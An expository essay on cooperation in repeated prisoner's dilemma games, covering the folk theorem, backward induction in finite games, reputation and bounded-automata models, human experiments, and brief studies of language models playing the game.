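# Does greater capability erode or sustain cooperation between agents who meet repeatedly?

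## Repeated games and the meaning of capability

In a repeated game, the same players play many times, so each can choose a move based on what the other did before. Game theorists use repeated games to study how cooperation survives between parties with no contract and no authority over them, such as rival states setting defence budgets or two firms setting prices. Even a selfish player may have reason to cooperate if the other player's future cooperation depends on it.

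To cooperate in a repeated game, players have to notice what the other side did, remember it, and work out what they would lose later by betraying now. Greater ability could therefore help players cooperate, but it may also help them see more quickly when they would gain from betrayal. Researchers have long asked which effect is stronger in people, and more recently they have asked the same about software agents, whose memory and computing power keep growing.

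### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research uses one small game. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose, at the same moment and without talking, either to cooperate or to defect. The name comes from a story about two accomplices in separate cells, each of whom can go free by informing on the other. In the version here the players collect points, and the first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row:

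| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is better either way, so a player can choose it without predicting what the opponent will do. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Yet both players would do better if they both cooperated, since each would earn 3 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is also better than taking turns exploiting each other, which earns each player an average of 2.5 per round.

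Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that in 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and that the two did not settle into steady defection. The mathematician John Nash replied that this did not undermine the analysis of a single round, because a long series of rounds is a different game. In the same short reply, he outlined most of what follows here.

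### Repetition and the threat of punishment

Suppose that after each round, another follows with probability δ, called the continuation probability. The players can expect two rounds in total when δ = 0.5 and five when δ = 0.8. δ can also represent a discount that players apply to later payoffs, which makes little difference to the mathematics.

Now let one player use grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and defecting ever after. The other player has two plans worth comparing. Cooperating throughout earns 3 in every round, for an expected total of

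3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Defecting at once earns 5. After that the grim trigger player defects for good, the best reply is to defect too, and every later round brings 1, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Defecting gains a player 2 points now but loses 2 points in each later round, so it has no net benefit once the players can expect at least one more round.

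No other threat deters defection better, because permanent defection is the worst punishment a defector can face. When the continuation probability is below one half, no pair of strategies can keep both players cooperating in every round. Players may still be able to take turns exploiting each other. With these payoffs, turn-taking backed by the threat of permanent defection if anyone skips a turn is an equilibrium at any continuation probability of at least one quarter. People seldom seem to find this arrangement in the laboratory.

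Grim trigger is harsh, since a single slip ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat is milder. It cooperates first, then copies the other player's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in the early 1980s by running computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated game against one another. Tit for tat won the first tournament, and then won a second whose entrants had all seen the results of the first. It is less special than that record suggests. With the payoffs here, it sustains cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least two thirds, because a player can defect, accept one round of punishment while cooperating, and defect again, earning 5 and 0 alternately. A strategy's score also depends on which others have entered, and when researchers staged a close copy of Axelrod's tournament some twenty years later, tit for tat came fourteenth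 out of fifty.

Grim trigger and tit for tat are two of a vast number of strategies that can be in equilibrium. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved the general result, known as the folk theorem, for two players who discount the future. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the opponent can hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, since a player can always defect and the opponent can do nothing worse than defect back. The proof relies on players following an agreed pattern under threat of punishment. If one of them departs from it, both switch to whatever hurts the other most, for a set number of rounds long enough to wipe out the gain. A player who fails to carry out the punishment is punished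 in turn. James Friedman had earlier proved a simpler version, in which players respond to any departure by returning to the single-round equilibrium forever, and this threat is enough for the prisoner's dilemma.

"Any feasible payoffs" includes some lopsided bargains. For example, two players could repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds, then one defects while the other cooperates. The favoured player averages about 3.67 points a round and the other player 2. Both averages exceed 1, so patient players can sustain this cycle in equilibrium too.

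Repeated games can also sustain permanent defection. Against a player who will defect whatever happens, the best reply is to defect in every round, however likely the game is to continue and however patient the players are. In *CoopEval*, a study of cooperation among language models, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the single round, enough repetition makes that outcome an equilibrium. They add that universal defection also remains an equilibrium in their games.

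### Possible, reached, observed

Economists have often assumed that players will cooperate wherever cooperation can be an equilibrium. That assumption combines three separate questions: whether a cooperative equilibrium exists, whether the players reach it, and how often an observer sees them cooperate.

In experiments, people cooperate much more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but many still defect, and cooperation rates vary widely across payoffs. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 participants made 157,170 choices. The participants played several repeated games in succession, generally with a new partner each time. By the seventh game, 14 percent of first-round moves were cooperative in settings where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, against 49 percent where it could.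 At a continuation probability of 0.75, the data covered fourteen sets of payoffs, all of which made cooperation an equilibrium, and first-round cooperation ranged from 0 to 76 percent across them.

Much of that variation comes from doubt about the partner. Grim trigger is a good choice against another grim trigger player and a poor one against a committed defector, who takes 5 in the first round and leaves the cooperator with 0. How confident must a player be? If the partner is certain to use either grim trigger or permanent defection, the payoffs above give these answers:

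| Chance of another round | Total from cooperating with a grim trigger player | Total from defecting on a grim trigger player | Chance that the partner uses grim trigger needed to make cooperating worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | certainty |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 1 in 7 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 1 in 17 |

When the continuation probability is exactly one half, cooperation is an equilibrium, but only a player certain that the other will cooperate would join it. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when it is worthwhile even for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, which here requires a continuation probability of at least 0.6. In the pooled data, risk dominance predicted cooperation somewhat better than the existence of a cooperative equilibrium did. In the seventh game, 56 percent of first-round moves were cooperative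 where cooperation was risk dominant and 16 percent where it was not. Still, Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where conditions were very favourable and players needed little trust for cooperation to be worthwhile.

Whether players come to cooperate also depends on their past experience. Participants whose last partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to open that way with the next one. Those whose previous game had lasted 15 rounds were 6 points more likely to do so than those whose game had lasted five. Experience also made people much more responsive to the continuation probability. For one fixed set of payoffs, estimated first-round cooperation was 13 points higher at a continuation probability of about 0.9 than at about 0.1 in the first repeated game, and 61 points higher in the fifteenth. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely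 Repeated Games*, by Dal Bó and Fréchette, reports an earlier experiment in which cooperation fell to low levels with experience when it could not be an equilibrium. Experiments in which each participant plays only one repeated game may therefore miss most of the effect, and so may similar tests of artificial agents that learn.

Experimenters usually report the cooperation rate, the share of moves that are cooperative, but this doesn't identify the players' strategies. A pair of grim trigger players and a pair of unconditional cooperators both score 100 percent, and nobody can tell the pairs apart until someone defects. Researchers therefore have to infer strategies from many games or ask players for them directly. Permanent defection, grim trigger and tit for tat account for most human play, while unconditional cooperation is rare.

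### What a more capable player has more of

"More capable" can mean several things in a repeated game, and they need not all affect cooperation in the same way. One is memory, or how much of the past a player's next move can depend on. Tit for tat uses only the previous round. Under grim trigger, a move can depend on what happened as early as the first round, but the player has to remember only whether the other player has ever defected. Another is computation, or how elaborate a strategy a player can find and carry out. Theorists often model limits on computation with finite automata, machines that have a fixed number of internal states.

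Foresight is how many rounds ahead a player plans. When the last round is known, a player with enough foresight can use backward induction, solving the game from its last round back to its first. Capacity to learn is how well a player improves its strategy with experience, including whether it allows for the other player's learning. Explicit reasoning is working through the situation step by step before moving. Some language models, known as reasoning models, do this in text, producing a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

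Experimenters can adjust these abilities one at a time in some artificial agents. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, in two simple simulated worlds. They could separately set the size of each learner's neural network, the amount of stored experience it trained on and the weight it gave to future rewards. Neither learner reasoned about how the other was learning, however large its network. These abilities are harder to separate in language models, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in several of these respects at once, so comparing the two cannot by itself show which difference changed the behaviour.

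Foresight, or how far ahead a player looks, is different from patience, which is how much the player values later payoffs. Suppose a player values a point in the next round at 0.6 of a point now, and the continuation probability is 0.8. The product is 0.48, just under the 0.5 that cooperation requires here, so the player defects against grim trigger despite fully foreseeing the punishment. A perfectly patient player with little foresight may also defect. If that player counts only the present round and the next one, defecting gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next round if there is one, so it looks attractive at any continuation probability below 1. Looking one round further lowers this threshold to about 0.62, and unlimited foresight lowers it to 0.5. More foresight therefore helps cooperation in this game, which has no known last round.

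In reinforcement learning, a single number, the discount factor, often sets both how patient an agent is and how far ahead it looks, so raising it increases both. Leibo and colleagues trained learners with a discount factor of 0.99 per time step, which meant that a reward a hundred steps away counted for just over a third as much as an immediate one.

The effect of greater capability also depends on who gains it. If only one player improves, that player may use the advantage to take more from a weaker partner. In the lopsided three-round cycle, for example, one side could get 3.67 points a round while the other gets 2, which is still more than the other would get under permanent defection. If both players improve, neither has a weaker partner to exploit, so evidence about one strong player among weak ones cannot show what happens when everyone is strong. A higher score for one player also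 doesn't mean a higher total for the pair, since the cycle yields about 5.67 points a round between them and steady cooperation yields 6.

### How a language model plays

To make a language model play, researchers describe the game in its prompt and read its answer as a move. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) described the payoffs in sentences, gave the two options the neutral names F and J, and asked for a one-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word). After each of the ten rounds, they added both players' moves and scores to the prompt. Tewolde and colleagues instructed the model to maximise its own total points and told it that another round would follow with 80 percent probability. Their prompt also listed the moves of the last three rounds. The model replied with a probability for each option, and a program drew the move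 from those probabilities. In set-ups like these, the experimenter decides how many past rounds the model can see.

Akata and colleagues scored each model by the points it earned, as a share of the most it could have earned. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored well in the prisoner's dilemma largely by defecting. If a partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even when the partner cooperated in every later round. Its high score reflects the points it won for itself in a game of fixed length, and is not evidence that it is good at cooperating.

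Tewolde and colleagues instead scored average payoffs from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). They tested six models, most of them from 2025, on four games with the same tension as the prisoner's dilemma. The average score rose from 0.07 in single rounds to 0.59 with repetition, at a setting where full cooperation was an equilibrium in all four games.

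## Foresight when the last round is known

Many repeated dealings have an end that both sides know in advance, such as the last month of a lease or the final delivery under a contract. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round, so that round lacks the threat that sustains cooperation in an open-ended game. Players with enough foresight can work out that every earlier round also lacks it.

### Backward induction over ten rounds

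Suppose Ann and Bob will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In round 10 there are no later rounds to influence, so each defects, as in a single-round game. In round 9, both can foresee that they will defect in round 10 whatever they do now, so cooperating would earn them nothing later and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. Each finishes with 10 points, when cooperating throughout would have given each of them 30.

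Harsher threats don't make cooperation possible. Any plan for the ten rounds that includes cooperation has a last round in which somebody cooperates. That player could gain at least a point by defecting in that round instead. The opponent couldn't retaliate, because both players already defect in every later round, and mutual defection is the worst that one player can impose on the other. Ann and Bob therefore defect in every round in every equilibrium, and would even if the game lasted a thousand rounds.

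This argument assumes that both players know which round is the last, look all the way ahead to it from round 1, and pursue every gain, even one that is tiny compared with their total. It also assumes that they know a great deal about each other. To defect in round 9 for the reason above, Ann must know that Bob is rational, since otherwise he might reward her in round 10. In round 8 she must also know that Bob knows that she is rational, since otherwise he might not defect in round 9. By round 1 this chain of knowledge has nine layers. Game theorists usually assume the whole chain by treating the players' rationality as common knowledge, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

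Cooperation can return when any one of these premises fails.

### An uncertain last round

If another round follows each round with probability 0.9, Ann and Bob still expect to play ten rounds on average, but they never know whether the current round is the last. Grim trigger then supports full cooperation, because 0.9 is well above the threshold of one half.

Much less uncertainty can be enough to sustain cooperation. In *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the game theorist Abraham Neyman showed that even when the number of rounds is finite, a very small departure from common knowledge of that number lets the players cooperate in equilibrium. They can then come close to any outcome that the folk theorem allows in an endless game.

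People respond to the difference too. The economist Pedro Dal Bó had participants play finite and open-ended games of the same expected length, and Dal Bó and Fréchette report that participants cooperated more in the open-ended games.

### A small doubt about the other player

In the best-known explanation of cooperation in finite games, the players still know which round is last and have complete foresight. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) changes only what the players know about each other. In its main model, Ann thinks there is a small chance, q, that Bob can only play tit for tat. Otherwise Bob is rational, and he knows which type he is.

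This doubt gives Ann a reason to try cooperating. Suppose she plans to cooperate until Bob defects, and to defect after that. Over ten rounds, she earns 30 points if Bob plays tit for tat and 9 if he always defects. If she defected throughout, she would earn 14 and 10. Even if she fears that a rational Bob will always defect, cooperating is the better plan when q is above 1/17.

Bob can see all this, so even a rational Bob has a reason to imitate tit for tat. If he defects after Ann has cooperated, he reveals that he is rational, since a tit for tat player would not have done that. This becomes common knowledge, backward induction applies, and both defect in every remaining round. Bob gains 2 points once but loses 2 points in each later round in which they would have kept cooperating, so defecting is attractive to him only near the end.

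Kreps and colleagues derive a bound from this reasoning. To calculate it for the payoffs used here, we let n be the number of rounds remaining and count only points above the 1 per round that mutual defection gives each player.

- If Bob gives himself away, he collects at most 4 such points now and none later.
- If he keeps imitating tit for tat, he loses at most 1 now. Ann can secure at least 2q(n − 2) − 2 over the later rounds by cooperating until he defects, and a tit for tat player finishes at most 5 points behind the opponent. Bob's later rounds are therefore worth at least 2q(n − 2) − 7.

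Imitation is better whenever 2q(n − 2) − 8 > 4, or

n > 2 + 6/q.

The players then defect only within the last 3 + 6/q rounds, unless they have settled on an equilibrium when another would be better for both. That means the last 63 rounds if q is 1 in 10 and the last 603 if q is 1 in 100, whether the game lasts a thousand rounds or a million. In the worse equilibria they may defect earlier, but the number of rounds with a defection still has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game.

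These ceilings are loose. Kreps and colleagues give an example in which their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds even though Ann, who is certain that Bob plays tit for tat, would defect only in the last one. For a game of ten rounds and a small doubt, the theorem therefore does not guarantee any cooperation, although Ann and Bob may well cooperate.

This can work even if Bob deceives no one. In one variant, he is rational and Ann knows it, but he isn't sure that she knows. He imitates tit for tat in the hope that she is unsure about him, and she plays along because she benefits from the pretence too. Kreps and colleagues add further layers of this uncertainty and find that the players cooperate until near the end as long as Bob's rationality is not common knowledge.

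The kind of doubt matters more than its size. Suppose Ann and Bob each think there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. In equilibrium, they can then cooperate until the last few rounds, but they can also fail to, because each cooperates only if they expect the other to. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both defect throughout.

In this model, foresight supports cooperation for most of the game. If Bob looked only at the present round and the next, he would see 2 points to gain now and at most 2 to lose, and would have little reason to guard his reputation. He guards it because he can see how much it will earn him over many rounds.

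### Players who ignore small gains

Another way to avoid backward induction is to drop the assumption that players pursue every gain. The economist Roy Radner's 1980 paper *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* studies firms that are content to come close to their best reply. These firms can sustain a cartel in equilibrium for any given length of time if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms. If there are many firms and the industry is short-lived, every such equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

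When both players use grim trigger in a prisoner's dilemma of known length, a player who deviates gains most by defecting in the last round, and that gain is 2 points. Averaged over n remaining rounds, it is 2/n a round. Players who ignore average gains of up to 0.1 can therefore cooperate in all but the last 19 rounds, however long the game is. Players who ignore only gains of up to 0.01 must defect for the last 199. Greater precision thus lengthens the stretch of defection at the end, which can fill a short game. Even with a tolerance of 0.1, players cannot sustain mutual cooperation in a ten-round game.

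It matters when the players measure the gain from defecting. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, examine a version of Radner's idea in which players judge their plans from the start of the game and discount later payoffs. If each round counts for 1 percent less than the one before, an extra 2 points in the thousandth round are worth less than a ten-thousandth of a point at the start, so ignoring them seems reasonable. But when the thousandth round arrives, the gain is worth 2 points. Mailath and colleagues therefore propose measuring each gain at the moment the player could take it. In their example, defecting always gains exactly 1 point in a round, so under this measure any tolerance below 1 point leaves permanent defection as the only approximate equilibrium.

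Averaging over the rounds that remain avoids this objection for most of the game, because a player far from the end has many rounds to spread the gain over. It is still a strong assumption, because players have to care about their average score, even though a gain of 2 points adds the same amount to their total however many rounds are left.

### Looking only a few rounds ahead

*Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) models two players with limited foresight who take turns to move in an endless game. On each turn, a player predicts a fixed number of the moves that would follow each available action, then chooses the action with the best discounted average payoff over that stretch. In equilibrium these predictions are correct, including those about actions the player does not take.

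Players can learn to make such predictions from experience, without understanding the whole game. In Jehiel's learning model, players begin with a set of possible forecasting rules and lose confidence in any that conflict with the moves they observe. They also make occasional mistakes, which expose wrong beliefs about moves that nobody normally makes. As the mistakes become rarer, the players almost surely end up in a limited-forecast equilibrium.

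Lilico (2003), in *Limited Foresight*, gives the example of a person who sees only one step ahead. This person can take 1 point and stop, or go on to a second choice between 2 points and 0. They know from experience that they always take the 0 at the second choice, but they can't yet see why, so they take the 1 point and stop. Someone with full foresight would go on and accept the 0 because of what comes after it.

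The economist Ariel Rubinstein objected that Jehiel's players treat their own future moves as given, although they control them. Lilico replied by proving that the concept is equivalent to one in which players plan their moves up to the horizon but discard any plan they would later abandon.

Jehiel's result about cooperation also depends on an assumption about how players view payoffs beyond their horizon. In *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001), players forecast a few rounds correctly but have only a vague sense of their payoffs after that, and this sense varies at random with their state of mind. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such players may cooperate in every round, and they can never settle into defecting in every round. In standard theory, permanent defection is always an equilibrium and cooperation is only a possibility.

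Short foresight therefore rules out endless defection only when the game has no known end and the players give some weight, however unsteady, to what they cannot foresee. Even then, the players may mix cooperation and defection. Unexpectedly, cooperation may also be easier to sustain when the players are not too patient, according to *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting* (Jehiel, 1998). The short-sighted player in the previous section defected even against grim trigger because it gave no weight to anything beyond its horizon.

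### How people learn to defect earlier

For a long time, experiments on games of known length seemed to contradict one another. In some, people defected earlier as they gained experience, as backward induction would suggest, and in others they defected later. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 reputation model directly and judged it a good predictor of behavior. In their ten-round games, the share of participants who cooperated in the opening round rose from 36 percent in the first game to 86 percent in the last, and the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 to 5.5.

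Those figures come from a re-analysis of the raw data from five earlier experiments in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), which also reports a new experiment. In the new experiment, undergraduates at New York University played 20 or 30 repeated games, each with a newly drawn partner and a known length of four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. A player who defected on a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator 22 under the "easy" payoffs, or 87 and 5 under the "difficult" ones.

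The table gives cooperation rates in percent, for the first 15 games and for later ones. Its second column shows how confident a player must be that the partner uses grim trigger, calculated the same way as for the open-ended games earlier.

| Game | Chance of a grim trigger partner needed | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
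| Difficult, 4 rounds | certainty | 29 | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49 | 57 | 8 | 4 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49 | 45 | 10 | 4 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80 | 88 | 9 | 3 |

The two middle rows show games of four and eight rounds, for which Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs so that cooperating required the same confidence in the partner. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games. If people cooperated more in longer games mainly because they cannot reason back through so many rounds, as many researchers had supposed, participants should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. Longer games instead seem to encourage cooperation mainly because they offer more rounds in which to enjoy its rewards, while the risk of cooperating in the first round stays the same.

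Embrey and colleagues also found out why the earlier studies disagreed. With experience, people increasingly adopt threshold strategies, in which they cooperate up to a chosen round and then defect, or defect sooner if their partner does. In the easy eight-round game, such strategies fit 57 percent of play in the first game and 89 percent in the last. Beginners often defect early and then return to cooperation, so cooperation in the early rounds rises as they learn to use thresholds. They also learn to set the threshold earlier, which reduces cooperation in the late rounds. An average over all rounds mixes the two effects, and which one dominates depends on the payoffs, the length of the game and how many games the participants play.

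With experience, players defect earlier, but the change is slow. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs who both cooperated in the first round, the most common round of first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Even in the thirtieth game, nearly everyone still cooperated in the first round.

Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and used the models to simulate up to 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent long after a laboratory session would have ended. But by the thousandth game, cooperation had fallen to 20 percent in round 4 and 1 percent in round 8, and was still declining. In the other three games, it quickly fell below 10 percent. When the simulated participants from the easy eight-round game faced the difficult payoffs, their cooperation dropped below 10 percent in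 under 50 games, so the payoffs explain the speed of the decline better than any difference in how the groups learned. The simulations extrapolate from at most 30 games per person, and Embrey and colleagues do not rule out that cooperation would eventually level off above zero.

Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found a similar pattern in computer simulations of populations in which more successful strategies spread. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods, but defectors eventually drove the cooperators extinct by exploiting them.

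The human data give some support to both the 1982 reputation model and Radner's model. Participants differed in how willing they were to cooperate, as the reputation model requires, but removing the most cooperative ones from the simulations did not speed up the collapse much. Participants also changed their beliefs about other people a lot from one game to the next, which the reputation model leaves out. In the easy eight-round game, many of them used a strategy that earned only a little less than the best one available, much as Radner supposed.

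Over many games, people in these experiments moved their own defection a step earlier after meeting partners who defected late. They had not reasoned back from the last round to the first before they started playing. A player who could do that would not need the thirty games to learn to defect earlier.

### Near and distant endings

Suppose Ann and Bob treat a ten-round game as open-ended until they can see the last round, then defect in every round that remains. If both see the end from round 8, they cooperate for seven rounds and earn 24 points each. If Ann alone sees it from round 7, she defects one round before Bob and earns 26, while he earns 21. If both see it from round 7, they earn 22 each. One more round of foresight raises a player's score whatever the other does, but both score lower when both have it than when neither does. These four scores therefore form another prisoner's dilemma.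 If each player keeps trying to see one round further than the other, they end up defecting from the first round, as backward induction predicts, and earn 10 points each.

If the end is far away, the same ability can protect cooperation, provided the players have some doubt about each other. A rational Bob with hundreds of rounds ahead keeps imitating tit for tat because he can foresee what he will gain from his reputation. As the last rounds approach, he can also see when that reputation is no longer worth keeping.

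An open-ended game has no last round to reason back from, and foresight mostly helps cooperation, because it lets players see what they would later lose by betraying each other. Jehiel's players are an exception, since they can cooperate with short foresight, but they do so by giving some value to a future they cannot see.

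## Limits on the size of strategies

Backward induction begins with a defection in the last round. To defect in that round and no earlier, Ann needs a strategy that counts the rounds up to the last one. If her strategy is too simple to count that far, she cannot defect only in the last round, so Bob has no such defection to anticipate in the round before.

Most possible strategies are very complex. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman considers the number of possible strategies for a hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. That number has more digits than all the world's books have letters. Game theorists have therefore asked what happens when players can use only strategies below a certain size.

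### Strategies as small machines

The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed measuring the size of a strategy with finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states, including a starting state. Each state specifies a move, either cooperate or defect. After each round, the machine's current state and the other player's move determine its next state. The size of a strategy is the number of states in the smallest machine that can play it.

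A machine that plays grim trigger needs two states. It starts in a cooperating state and stays there as long as the other player cooperates. The other player's first defection moves it permanently to a defecting state. Tit for tat uses the same two states and differs only in that it returns to the cooperating state when the other player cooperates.

A machine's only memory is its current state. If two different histories lead to the same state, the machine behaves identically after both. To count 50 identical rounds, it must therefore pass through 50 different states.

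### A hundred rounds and 99 states

Suppose Ann and Bob play exactly 100 rounds, and each must pick a machine with at most 99 states. Bob picks grim trigger. If Ann also picks it, each earns 300 points. Could she earn more with a different machine?

Suppose Bob plays grim trigger and Ann's machine has at most 99 states. Bob cooperates as long as Ann does, so her machine receives the same input every round until it defects. If it cooperates in each of the first 99 rounds, it has either used 99 different states, which are all the states it has, or returned to an earlier state and entered a loop. Every state it has used cooperates, so in both cases it also cooperates in round 100. Ann's machine therefore either never defects or first defects by round 99.

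Ann doesn't profit from defecting in round 99 or earlier. She gains 2 points in the round when she first defects, but loses at least 2 in every later round, and there is at least one. If she first defects in round 99 she breaks even at 300 points, and if she does so earlier she finishes with less. Mutual grim trigger is therefore an equilibrium, in which Ann and Bob cooperate in all 100 rounds even though both know exactly how long the game is.

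This equilibrium fails if machines can have one more state. A machine with 100 states can use 99 to count cooperative rounds and the last to defect, which earns 99 × 3 + 5 = 302 points.

Tit for tat fails at a much smaller size. Mutual tit for tat is an equilibrium of this game only if neither player can use more than 49 states. With 50 states, a player can run a loop that cooperates 49 times and then defects once, so that it defects in rounds 50 and 100. Against tit for tat, this loop gains 2 points in round 50, loses 3 in round 51 when tit for tat retaliates, and gains 2 in round 100, when retaliation is no longer possible. It finishes with 301 points, one more than constant cooperation would earn.

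Limiting one player can be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose Ann can use at most 97 states and Bob as many as he likes. Ann plays grim trigger. Bob does the same for 99 rounds but always defects in the last, which takes 100 states and earns him 302 points to her 297. Ann would earn more by defecting one or two rounds before Bob does, but with 97 states the latest round in which she can first defect is round 97, which would leave her with 296. Neither can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium with 99 rounds of mutual cooperation. If Ann had 98 states, she could wait until round 98 to defect and earn 298, so this would no longer be an equilibrium.

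### Much larger machines

Cooperation can also survive when the machines have far more states than the game has rounds, as Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Let T be the number of rounds and k any whole number. If T is large enough (the theorem does not specify how large), and the limits on both players' machines lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states, then some equilibrium gives each player an average within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. With k = 10, the players can average at least 2.9 points a round even if their machines have as many as T^10 states.

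These equilibria are mixed, which means that each player draws a machine at random from a set of machines, with fixed probabilities.

*Finitely repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman, 1998) proves a later theorem that needs a moderate limit on only one of the two machines. The smaller limit must keep growing as the game gets longer, but more slowly than any exponential function of the number of rounds. The other machine can be any size. In a long prisoner's dilemma, the players can then come close to any feasible payoffs that give each of them at least 1. This is essentially the range the folk theorem allows in an endless game, from full cooperation down to mutual defection.

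Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis gave an explicit bound in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality* (1994). In the version given by Tillett, in *Bounded Rationality in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the game has n rounds and ε is the amount of payoff the players are prepared to give up. If at least one player's limit is below 2^(cn) states, where

c = ε / (6(1 + ε)),

then some mixed equilibrium gives each player an average of at least 3 − ε.

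For an average of 2.9, c is about 0.015. One player's limit must then be below about 36,000 states in a game of 1,000 rounds, and below about 1.3 billion in a game of 2,000. Over 100 rounds the same formula allows fewer than three states, so the counting argument above is much more informative for short games. These figures indicate only the scale, because Papadimitriou and Yannakakis used a temptation payoff of 4, and a payoff of 5 could change the constant.

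Cooperation does have a ceiling. A machine can play any strategy at all if it has a separate state for every sequence of moves that the other player could have made so far. Over n rounds that takes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1

states, or roughly 10^30 for a hundred rounds. If both players have that many, the limit no longer binds, and they defect in every round of every equilibrium, as in the unrestricted game. Well below this ceiling, the formula of Papadimitriou and Yannakakis already stops being useful. At 2^(n/9) states it promises an average of only 1, which players can get by always defecting.

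### How the agreed play uses up the states

In these equilibria, a machine with a million states doesn't defect in the last round, even though it could easily count to 1,000, because the agreed pattern of play uses its states for something else. *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, a set of slides by Yue and Mengrui on the 1994 paper, describes the pattern as an exchange of business cards. Each player opens with a random sequence of moves, which the other has to remember. They then cooperate for a long stretch, after which each proves that it still remembers the other's sequence. The cooperation and the checks repeat in a loop, and any departure leads to defection for the rest of the game.

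A rough example shows how this prevents counting. If each sequence has 20 binary digits, there are about a million possible sequences. A machine that must be able to reproduce any of them needs a million different states at every point in the loop, or about 500 million states for a loop of 500 rounds. To also keep track of the current round in a game of 10,000 rounds, it would need about 10 billion. A player limited to 600 million states can remember the sequence but cannot also count the rounds. It could free some states by ignoring some of the possible sequences, but if one of those came up, it would fail the next check and lose the rest of the cooperation.

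The opening exchange must not reward players for choosing sequences full of defections, or they would stop choosing at random. One simple solution is to write each digit as either "cooperate, then defect" or "defect, then cooperate". Against an opponent who picks between the two at random, each earns an average of 4.5 points over the two rounds.

That is less than the 6 points two rounds of cooperation would bring, so long sequences lower the players' scores. The theorems depend on exponential growth because each extra digit doubles the number of states the sequence occupies, so a fairly short sequence can fill even a very large machine. If the limit on states grows more slowly than an exponential function, the exchange and the checks take up a shrinking share of the game as it gets longer, and the average score approaches 3. If the limit grows exponentially, they take up a fixed share, and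 the players lose a fixed part of their gains.

The bounds that Neyman describes as possibly very large are large in number of states but take up very little computer memory. A device with b bits of memory has 2^b possible states, so 36,000 states correspond to about 15 bits. Recording every move the other player makes in 1,000 rounds takes 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, so an ordinary program can easily exceed the bounds. These theorems therefore give little reason to expect cooperation from software that can store the whole game. They apply better when someone has deliberately kept the strategies simple, or when complexity carries a penalty. In a long enough game, even a small penalty for using memory makes mutual tit for tat an equilibrium, according to *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008).

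### Mistakes

Mor and Rosenschein object in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that equilibria of this kind depend on "exhausting" the machine with a complicated pattern, and that such a pattern will collapse as soon as there is noise (occasional mistakes in play).

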